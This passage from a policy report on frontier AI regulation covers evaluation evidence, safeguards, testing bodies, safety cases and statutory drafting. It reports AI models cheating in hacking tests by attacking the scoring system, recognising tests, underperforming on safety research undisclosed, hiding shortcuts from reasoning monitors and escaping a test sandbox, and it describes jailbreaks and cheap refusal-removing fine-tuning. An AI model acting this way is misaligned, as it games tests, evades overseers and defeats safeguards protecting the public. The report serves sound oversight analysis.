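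By the same kind of calculation as before, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and 11 in 11 imply at least 76 per cent. If the interrupted run counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's figure would fall to about 66 per cent. These figures apply only to the conditions of the test, and several of those conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
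- The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching for an attack.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation.
- A setup error in a router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected servers directly.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI considers that the error in effect gave the models a foothold inside the network from the start.

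Under a statute, this result would be strong evidence that both Astra models can go from a foothold to control of a well-secured network without human help, if nobody intervenes. It would not prove that they can get in from outside or avoid a security team, or that a customer could get the public version to take control of a network. It also would not establish a catastrophic risk under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because their definitions also require a foreseeable risk of large-scale harm.

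The setup error would matter most if the statute prescribed an attack from outside. The developer could argue that AISI had not run the test the law required, and a court might have to disregard all 23 successes. A regulator free to weigh the evidence could still use them to show what the models can do from inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would prove much less. According to Thesis9, AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

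The choice of test could also decide whether a law restricts a model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in the company's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware. A statute restricting models that could solve an Elite challenge would therefore not cover GPT-6 Astra, but one restricting models that could solve Zero Energy would. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different tasks.

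At $168 each, 299 attempts would cost about $50,000, which a testing institute could easily afford. Many criminal groups could afford it too, which is a reason to set the limit for hacking well below 1 per cent. Active defenders would make repeated attempts harder, but the test did not measure by how much.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps people do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that modelled the work of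 building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

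Other results pointed towards some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

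The trial was too small, given how few participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent in the internet group and 40 per cent in the AI group. At the lower rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Under a statute about "substantially lowering the barrier" for non-experts, the outcome would depend on whether the regulator had to prove a substantial effect or the developer had to disprove one, because neither could meet that burden. A numerical definition would help. If "substantial" meant at least tripling novices' success, the developer would have a reasonable case, because both ranges end at 2.62.

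Even then, the finding would cover only mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training in prompting. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so completing its tasks would not show that a novice could carry out the whole project.

The trial is most useful as a check on cheaper tests. Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A statute that restricted a model because of its written test results could therefore rest on a large overestimate of how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory. But a trial like this takes too long to be the basis for deciding whether a developer may release a particular model. Participants finished in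 August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the trial ended.

### How scores mislead

A test with a small token budget can greatly understate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that leading models complete 80 per cent of the time. That length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when AISI increased the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

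Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones, so a test with a budget fixed by statute could underestimate each new generation by a wider margin. A better rule would require the tester to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. For some subjects this would take little extra testing, since every model in AISI's comparison levelled off within its usual budget on a set of healthcare tasks.

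Cheating can inflate a model's score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to take forbidden shortcuts in hacking tests, such as attacking the system that ran the test. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Neither asking the models afterwards nor reading their written reasoning reliably revealed the cheating. AISI staff therefore review transcripts before publishing a capability result, and a statute could require the same before a score has any legal effect. An attempt that breaks the rules can still be useful evidence, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown it can break into a computer.

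A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent sealed inside its research platform had worked out the organisation's name and reconstructed part of its recent research activity. By contrast, the models in Anthropic's incidents mistook real companies' systems for a simulation. Recognising a test matters for a capability result if the model then performs below its ability. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

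Testers can look for hidden ability by training the model briefly on correct solutions and checking whether its score rises more than so little training should explain. They can also compare its scores on the same task in different settings. Neither method is certain to expose a model that fails on purpose, so the law should give a low score less weight than a high one. A high score is better evidence because, once testers have ruled out cheating, a model can hardly succeed at a task that is beyond it.

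Developers can also train to the test, although a developer facing restrictions would want to lower scores, not raise them as schools usually do. If a statute named a public set of questions about pathogens, N's developer could train N to get those questions wrong while leaving it able to answer similar ones. Drawing secret questions at random from a large collection would make this harder. But secrecy does not last. AISI has published a technical report on Zero Energy, and future models may learn from it.

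Results also go out of date, even when a model's weights stay the same. People may build better tools for the model and running it may become cheaper, so an attack that was too expensive when the model was tested may become affordable. Comparisons with other models go out of date even faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed that trend (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

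A statute could make each result expire after a set period, such as six months, and require a new test sooner if the developer connects the model to powerful new tools. ARI also wants evaluations to continue after release.

### Who should run the test

The developer knows the model best and can test it throughout training, but it also has the most to gain from a low score on dangerous capabilities. Its results are good enough for publication and notice to government, where a high score is an admission against its own interest, but they are weak grounds for exempting a model from any duty.

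A government institute has no product to sell and can hold secret information about weapons. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, and developers trust it enough to let it switch off their filters. In the United States, CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). These arrangements depend on the companies' cooperation, so a law that relied on them would have to add a right of access. In October 2026, federal agencies only recommended independent testing, in voluntary guidance (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

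Time is another constraint. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ended on 13 November after four days, according to Constantin. OpenAI published its report on the model on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. If a law required independent results to be published by the day of release, the institute would have to work faster or the developer would have to delay the release.

Licensed private verifiers could add capacity. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the FRONTIER Act's licensing system to attract former AI company engineers and other specialists. He argues that verifiers would compete on reputation and would lose their licences for biased or careless work. But the bill lets each developer choose its verifier. King acknowledges that no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow, and a verifier could earn that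 reputation by being thorough.

Existing private testers also depend on developers for access. METR disclosed that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. A statute could forbid developers from requiring such approval, except to protect trade secrets or keep dangerous details from being published.

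The statistics give another reason to limit the developer's choice. In the ten-attempt test with a pass mark of one success, the dangerous model has a 15 per cent chance of passing. If its developer could hire three testers and submit only the best result, the chance would rise to about 38 per cent. A duty to register every test in advance and report every result would prevent this. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before their trial began, for much the same reason.

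ARI would start with government testing and bring in private bodies only where enough qualified ones exist. In the final phase of its proposal, the developer would choose one tester for each type of risk and the government would assign another, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. Developers would pay testing fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no tester could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. ARI expects the government to have too few staff to test every model as the number of developers grows, but it would keep some government testing permanently. This is sensible because officials who never run tests would find it hard to judge whether a private tester had done one well.

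### Fixed pass marks or evidence to weigh

With a fixed pass mark, a developer knows in advance what result will bring restrictions. The mark applies equally to M and N, and a company can't avoid it by lobbying. A fixed mark also makes it harder for the government to block a release without giving its criteria. King suggests a modest version, in which a high enough score on any one of several benchmarks would bring a model under the law, whatever its training compute. The Department of Commerce would choose and update the benchmarks.

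The argument for weighing results is that no number captures everything that affects what they mean. Applying a fixed mark would mean either ignoring the setup error in Zero Energy or throwing out the whole test because of it. It would also have given opposite answers for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how METR scored the cheating. King himself opposes writing detailed technical standards into the statute because they would soon be out of date.

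Relying on judgement to interpret test results also has drawbacks. Experts can disagree for months while a model is in use, and an official who wants to avoid a dispute with a large company can always find a reason to ask for more evidence. A developer could also present so many favourable tests that the unfavourable one seems unimportant.

A law can use both methods if the pass mark works in one direction only. If M scored above the mark, its developer would have to notify the regulator, commission a second test and restrict access during that test. A score below the mark would not exempt M from anything. Before imposing a longer restriction or a ban, the regulator would have to weigh all the evidence and give reasons that a court could review.

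Publishing a model's weights justifies a stricter rule, because nobody can reverse it. Before publication, the model could have to score below the threshold in an independent test where the testers have a high budget and may train it further. The developer could also have to satisfy the regulator that the rest of the evidence supports the same conclusion. This rule would keep the weights of some harmless models unpublished for longer, but their developers could apply again with better evidence.

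## Specifying safeguards in training and operation

Suppose an independent test finds that M can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The law then has to specify what M's developer must do. The developer can change what M learns or how it responds, filter what passes between M and its users, or restrict who can copy the weights. Several of these measures stop working once the weights are public.

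| Measure | What it changes | After the weights are published |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous training data | What the model learns | Still works, until someone teaches the model what is missing |
| Training the model to refuse | How the model responds | Still works, until someone retrains the model, which is cheap |
| Input and output filters | What reaches the model and the user | Lost, because people can run the model without them |
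| Monitoring | What the developer notices | Lost |
| Containment during tests | What the model can reach | Covers only the developer's own tests |
| Security of the weights | Who can copy the model | No longer serves a purpose |

### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can delete material on virology or hacking from its training text before training a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text related to biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and filtering did not harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, so a model with a web browser could look up the information that had been filtered out.

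The Chinese company Moonshot tried a similar measure on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. During development the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

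Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, given the source code and a short hint. The uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released model therefore kept about five sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

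An attacker could make up most of the difference by trying again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the cut lowered that chance from about 54 to 42 per cent, and with four attempts the released model would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The cut may also have had less effect than the difference in scores implies. All the scores Moonshot gave fit a test of 21 tasks, in which the uncut version would have solved 19 and the released model 17, and chance could easily produce a difference of two tasks.

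Moonshot justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It did not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so the cut lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above V4.1-Flash's to below it. Moonshot's comparison is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, but the same reasoning would let each developer release a model almost as dangerous as the last one.

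The removal probably achieved so little for two reasons. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so the cuts could not undo what K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing data may work better for biology, where an attacker needs more specialised facts.

### Training a model to refuse

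Developers teach a model to refuse mainly during post-training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was surprised to find that most of the safety-related properties of its Gemini models came from pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, rather than from reinforcement learning. The team cautions that this may not be true of other models or future versions of Gemini. A law requiring safety training during reinforcement learning could therefore have targeted the wrong stage for Gemini.

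Refusals are easy to train away. In 2023 Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A developer can check the examples customers submit to such a service, but nobody can check what people do with a downloaded copy of a model.

Some models rarely refuse. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. On the 32-step test The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A duty to train a model to refuse would need to include a test of whether it does.

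A milder duty would require developers to publish a document describing how a model is supposed to behave. Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, written during the debate over SB 1047, suggests making such documents mandatory. If a model then helped with a crime, a regulator could see whether a refusal had failed or the developer had never intended one, and could hold the developer more responsible for behaviour it intended. The document would not make refusals harder to remove.

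### Filters and monitoring

An input filter checks a request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Both are usually smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The filters cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also increased computing use by about 24 per cent and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four people got past the filters on all eight levels, one of them with a method that worked on every question.

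A statute could require developers to report all three of these measurements: how often attacks succeed, what the filter costs to run and how many legitimate users it blocks. A developer that reported only blocked attacks could score very well by refusing every question about biology.

Filters can miss an attacker who divides a dangerous question into harmless parts. Monitoring many requests over time can catch this, and the developer can then close the attacker's account. Developers also monitor the models themselves for misbehaviour, partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

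Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how training can damage this kind of monitoring. It analyses a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes.

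According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, for example from 100 to 126, the number taken without mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

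In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. A regulator who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have thought the training a success.

### Containment during tests

Containment means running a model where it cannot reach the internet, other companies' systems or the developer's own important code. The incidents of summer 2026 showed that containment can fail through a configuration mistake or because the model finds a way out. Constantin writes that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

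A statute could require the developer to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each series of tests. It could also require that the run stop automatically if the model makes an outside connection, and that someone be available at all hours to end it. An alarm for such connections would be useful even if the model was cleverer than the people who built the environment, provided the model could not switch it off.

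### Three ways to write the duty

A law can require a developer to use a specified method, achieve a specified result, or write a reasoned plan and follow it.

A required method is the easiest of these to check. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. An inspector can easily check whether a switch exists and works. But the switch would not affect copies of published or stolen weights.

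Mandating a training method is riskier because its effects are hard to predict. Moonshot could have complied with a statute requiring developers to remove cyberattack material from training and still released a model that solved 81 per cent of the tasks. A requirement to penalise any reasoning about shortcuts could have made misbehaviour harder to detect.

A better duty would require the developer to measure what the training achieved, using evidence that the training did not directly reward or penalise. For Google's run, that means examining the solutions as well as the reasoning. For a data removal, it means comparing versions of the model trained with and without the removed data, as Moonshot did. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same comparison. Training a second version of a large model is expensive, so a law might accept a comparison on a smaller model or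 one that covers only the last stages of training.

The evidence for banning training penalties on a model's written reasoning is better than the evidence for most training rules. Google deliberately avoids such penalties, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. But Google has applied one by accident, so a ban would work only if developers also had to check for accidental penalties. Models may also come to reason in ways that people cannot read, and a ban would then protect very little.

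Prescribing a result lets developers choose their methods and replace them as the technology changes. But it requires testing the result reliably, which is difficult. A duty to plan can cover dangers that nobody can yet test for, but its value depends on what the developer puts in the plan.

### Protecting weights, written three ways

Almost all supporters of frontier regulation want developers to protect their weights from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways of stealing weights and set out five levels of security. The third level should stop criminal gangs and most dishonest employees, and the fifth should stop the most determined operations by the most capable states. The table gives a possible clause in each form.

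| Form | Possible wording | How to comply without making anyone safer |
|---|---|---|
| Method | "The developer shall encrypt stored weights, require two employees to approve each access, and log every access." | Leave the weights exposed while the model runs, approve every request and never read the logs |
| Result | "The developer shall ensure that no unauthorised person obtains the weights." | Rely on luck, and avoid looking for signs of theft |
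| Plan | "The developer shall publish a plan to protect the weights, explain why it is adequate, and follow it." | Plan only for amateur hackers, and follow the plan perfectly |

A rule that prescribes a method could be more demanding, for example by capping the data that leaves the servers at 10 gigabytes a day. If M has 400 billion parameters of two bytes each, its weights fill about 800 gigabytes, and a complete copy would take 80 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of that size, with some loss of quality, and finish in 20 days. An employee who could carry out a storage drive would not need the network.

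A clause requiring developers to prevent theft of model weights targets the result the public cares about, but a breach becomes visible only after a theft, and perhaps not even then. The law could instead require that the weights withstand a three-month attempt by professional hackers to copy them. A developer could still pass this test by hiring a mediocre team, forbidding it to bribe employees, or tightening security only for those three months.

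The FRONTIER Act frames security as a planning duty. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large developer's framework must include information on how it carries out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The clause does not specify which attackers the developer must defend against, so a company could prepare for criminals but not for foreign intelligence services, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements ruled that out.

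Under the EU's code of practice, the provider names the attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This avoids pointless expense, but a single open-weight release could end the duty for many other models.

A combination of these approaches would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. The statute could specify which kinds of attackers the safeguards must withstand, the regulator could require a few basic methods such as a cap on outgoing data, and the developer could plan the rest. An outside team that the developer had not chosen would then attack without warning, and could use dishonest insiders. None of this could guarantee that an attack by a capable state would fail, and a developer should not automatically be liable if one succeeded.

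### How much is enough

Even a well-written duty to use safeguards leaves open how much risk may remain. Laws and proposals have answered this in several ways.

| Standard | What a court or regulator has to decide | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care, in SB 1047 | Did the developer take the precautions a careful developer would? | What other precautions existed, and what they cost |
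| No unreasonable risk, in the original RAISE Act | Is the remaining risk too high, however careful the developer was? | An estimate of the remaining risk |
| Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, in the FRONTIER Act | Is the model worth its risk overall? | The probability and size of both |
| Acceptable risk, in the EU code | Did the provider set defensible limits and stay within them? | Its limits, its reasons and its test results |
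| A rising federal minimum, in ARI's proposal | Does the developer's framework meet the current standard? | A comparison with the published standard |

Reasonable care is the usual standard in American negligence law, so courts have long experience with it. SB 1047 originally required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but legislators changed this to reasonable care in August 2024 after companies objected that they could not give such an assurance. Under a reasonable care standard, the usual practice of other companies would be relevant evidence but not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most other tugs had none either. It would be risky to let common practice define reasonable care when there are only five to ten companies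 at the frontier.

SB 1047 also forbade a developer to release a covered model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and the original RAISE Act did the same. Suppose M's developer has tried every known safeguard and outsiders can still get M to help with a weapon. The developer has taken reasonable care, but releasing M could still create an unreasonable risk. In such a case, the unreasonable-risk standard protects the public better than a duty of reasonable care, but it requires somebody to estimate a risk for which there is little history.

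The FRONTIER Act's standard is less protective than it sounds. Suppose M brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of an incident that kills 100,000 people. At $13 million per life, roughly the value that American transport officials use, the expected loss is $13 billion a year, so the benefits outweigh the risk and M meets the standard. Competent experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1 or 4 per cent, and at 4 per cent the expected loss would be $52 billion and M would fail.

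Suppose a new filter that costs $20 million a year would lower the chance from 1 to 0.6 per cent. It would save $5.2 billion in expected losses, and a developer taking reasonable care would surely install it. The FRONTIER Act's standard would not require the filter, because it only compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, and M's benefits already outweigh its risk, however cheaply the developer could make it safer. A drafter could fix this by also requiring every safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes. The calculation also lets benefits to customers offset dangers to people who never use the model, and the decision to allow that is as much political as technical.

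Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code promise to analyse, in particular, the risks of biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They divide each risk into measurable levels, mainly by what a model can do, and justify which levels they consider acceptable. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable with a margin for error. The code also says that safeguards should withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, to a degree that depends on how the company releases the model. These commitments give the AI Office something definite to check, although two companies could set different limits for the same risk and each justify its own.

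ARI would have the government write the limits and revise them regularly. Under its proposal, "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it", so if one developer showed that a better safeguard worked, the others might have to match it in the next round. The public's margin of safety could never fall below the previous level, but the regulator could relax a technical requirement that better science had made unnecessary. A rule against ever removing a safeguard could have kept a mistake like Google's penalty in place. Development or deployment would stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate.

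Compliance would be easier to establish under ARI's standard than under the other four, because most of the argument about risk would take place earlier, when the regulator wrote the standard. A developer might hesitate to demonstrate an expensive new safeguard that could become compulsory, although its competitors would then have to pay for it too.

### Safety cases

A developer can use a safety case to show that the remaining risk is low enough. British defence rules define a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms also write them.

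In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments a developer might make. The model might be unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls might prevent one, the model might be trustworthy although it could cause one, or trustworthy AI advisers might judge it safe. Since the test showed that M can help a novice grow a virus, its developer cannot argue inability and will probably have to rely on controls. Its case might have this structure:

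- **Main claim.** M-Public will not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.
- **Filters.** They block nearly all dangerous requests, as attack tests show.
- **Monitoring.** The developer closes an account before repeated attempts succeed, as trials with hired attackers show.
- **Security.** Nobody can avoid these controls by stealing the weights, as an outside security test shows.

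Writing the argument out makes its weak points easier to find. Suppose each dangerous request has a 4.4 per cent chance of getting past the filters, the figure from Anthropic's 2025 test, and the developer closes an account after five attempts. If the attempts are independent, one account has about a 20 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Someone who opens ten accounts has about an 89 per cent chance. The developer therefore also needs to show that people cannot easily open new accounts, with evidence such as identity checks. One answer would rarely be enough to make a weapon, so the developer could also show how many answers an attacker would need.

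The engineer Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. An earlier example was the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

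The problem is in some ways worse for frontier models. Engineers understood how a Nimrod's fuel pipes worked, but nobody can explain most of a large model's behaviour from its weights. A list of dangers can also miss a danger nobody has thought of, and a developer under pressure to release a model will want the argument to succeed.

These are good reasons to distrust a safety case that only the developer has examined, but weaker reasons to do without one, because the developer will argue for release anyway and a written argument is easier to challenge. A statute could require a separate team to write the strongest case against release, to be submitted with the safety case. It could also require the developer to state in advance what evidence would prove its argument wrong. ARI would require developers to explain why their evaluation methods are sufficient, which is a modest version of the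 same idea.

Outsiders can criticise a case only if they can read it. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer remove its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from published reports, but the developer must justify each removal and give the government the full text. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of a filter helps people get past it. The developer could still publish the structure of its argument and the main test results.

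### How developers have changed their own commitments

A duty to follow a plan changes whenever the developer revises the plan, and developers have revised theirs often. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional form of that promise and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would take the lead. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

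Anthropic also changed its standard for protecting weights in May 2025, about a week before it first applied the standard to a released model. The new version no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stopping every such employee may be unrealistic, but the timing shows how a developer could discover that it can't meet its own standard, rewrite it and then comply.

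Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of some of its highest-priority safety goals. In the autumn of 2026, Cheng pointed out that the roadmap had no goal for alignment, the work of making models pursue what people intend. Publishing the roadmap made the omission easy to notice, but no law required the company to correct it.

Other changes have made developers more cautious. Moonshot had no legal duty to adopt its rule about not extending the limits of hacking ability. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A law that made every change difficult would discourage companies from trying stricter promises, since they could not easily withdraw one that turned out to be useless.

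A statute could let a developer strengthen its plan at any time, but apply a weaker version only to models whose training began after the developer published it. M's developer would then have to meet the standard in force when M's training started, or convince the regulator that the standard had been a mistake.

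## Deciding who sets the details, and within what legal limits

A developer that writes its own safety plan decides much of what the law requires of it. The legislature could instead set more of the details in the statute, or leave them to an agency or a standards body. This choice affects how quickly the details can change and how easily a company can challenge them in court.

### Principles and rules

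A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to frontier AI. One of its sample principles is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule would instead specify the protocol a developer must follow when testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Many duties fall between the two.

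| | Specific rule | Broad principle |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The company knows in advance what it must do | The company may learn what it should have done only when a regulator judges its conduct |
| Enforcement | Usually cheap, because an inspector compares conduct with the text | Usually expensive, because each case needs expert judgement |
| Durability | Needs frequent updates | Lasts longer |
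| Typical failure | Companies tick boxes or exploit loopholes | Reckless companies do too little and cautious ones too much |

Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen as an example of gaming a rule. The company programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" advises legislators to start with principles for most duties, have regulators and outside experts closely supervise how developers comply, and write more rules as good practice becomes clear. Reporting duties can be specific from the start, because governments already know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

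This advice rests on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. Regulators know less than the companies, but can judge a safety practice more easily than they can write one. Frontier developers are rich enough to cope with some uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that if any of these is wrong, a legislature might do better with more rules.

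The assumption about regulators' knowledge has weakened since 2024, at least in Britain, where AISI now builds difficult tests. The advice also depends heavily on supervision, because a developer can interpret "safe and secure" however it likes if nobody competent checks.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules for power plants towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had become burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. But Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry did, because the military had developed the technology. This differs from AI, where the companies had the knowledge first.

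### Four places for a detail

A statute has the most democratic legitimacy and is the hardest to challenge, but it is the slowest to change. An agency can hire specialists and amend its rules more easily, but its officials are unelected.

Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical standards. They draw on the knowledge of working engineers, but they can take years to reach agreement, and industry members may dominate. Standards are usually voluntary, though in the EU a company that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the law.

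A developer knows its models best and can change its own framework fastest, but it has the weakest claim to decide how much risk the public should bear.

Most details need more than one of these places. The table shows one way to divide four of them.

| Detail | Statute | Agency rule | Technical standard | Developer's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute number | First figure and its purpose | Updates | Method of counting | Nothing |
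| List of risks | Main list | Additions | Shared terms | Further risks the developer finds |
| Test protocol | Duty to test, and who tests | Minimum conditions | Format for results | Prompts and tools suited to the model |
| Security level | Attackers to withstand | A few basic methods | Detailed controls | The remaining measures |

The list of risks belongs mainly in the statute because choosing which harms matter most is a political decision, and the list should not need to change every year. The compute threshold is just as easy to write into a statute but goes out of date much faster.

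Schuett and colleagues would keep test protocols abstract even in voluntary standards, because the best way to bring out a model's abilities varies by model. An agency could still set minimum conditions, such as a review of transcripts. It should not put the test tasks themselves in a rule, because the tasks need to stay secret and American agencies normally have to publish their rules.

Schuett and colleagues favour a middle level of detail for security rules. The right controls depend on how each company runs its computers, but national security officials know much about hostile states' methods that companies may not.

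### The "small electric motor" case

An American agency can fill in details only if Congress has given it the power. LawAI uses a dispute over electric motors to illustrate this limit.

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act defined a "small electric motor" but did not make clear which motors were small. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule covering motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough for the department to win under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference.

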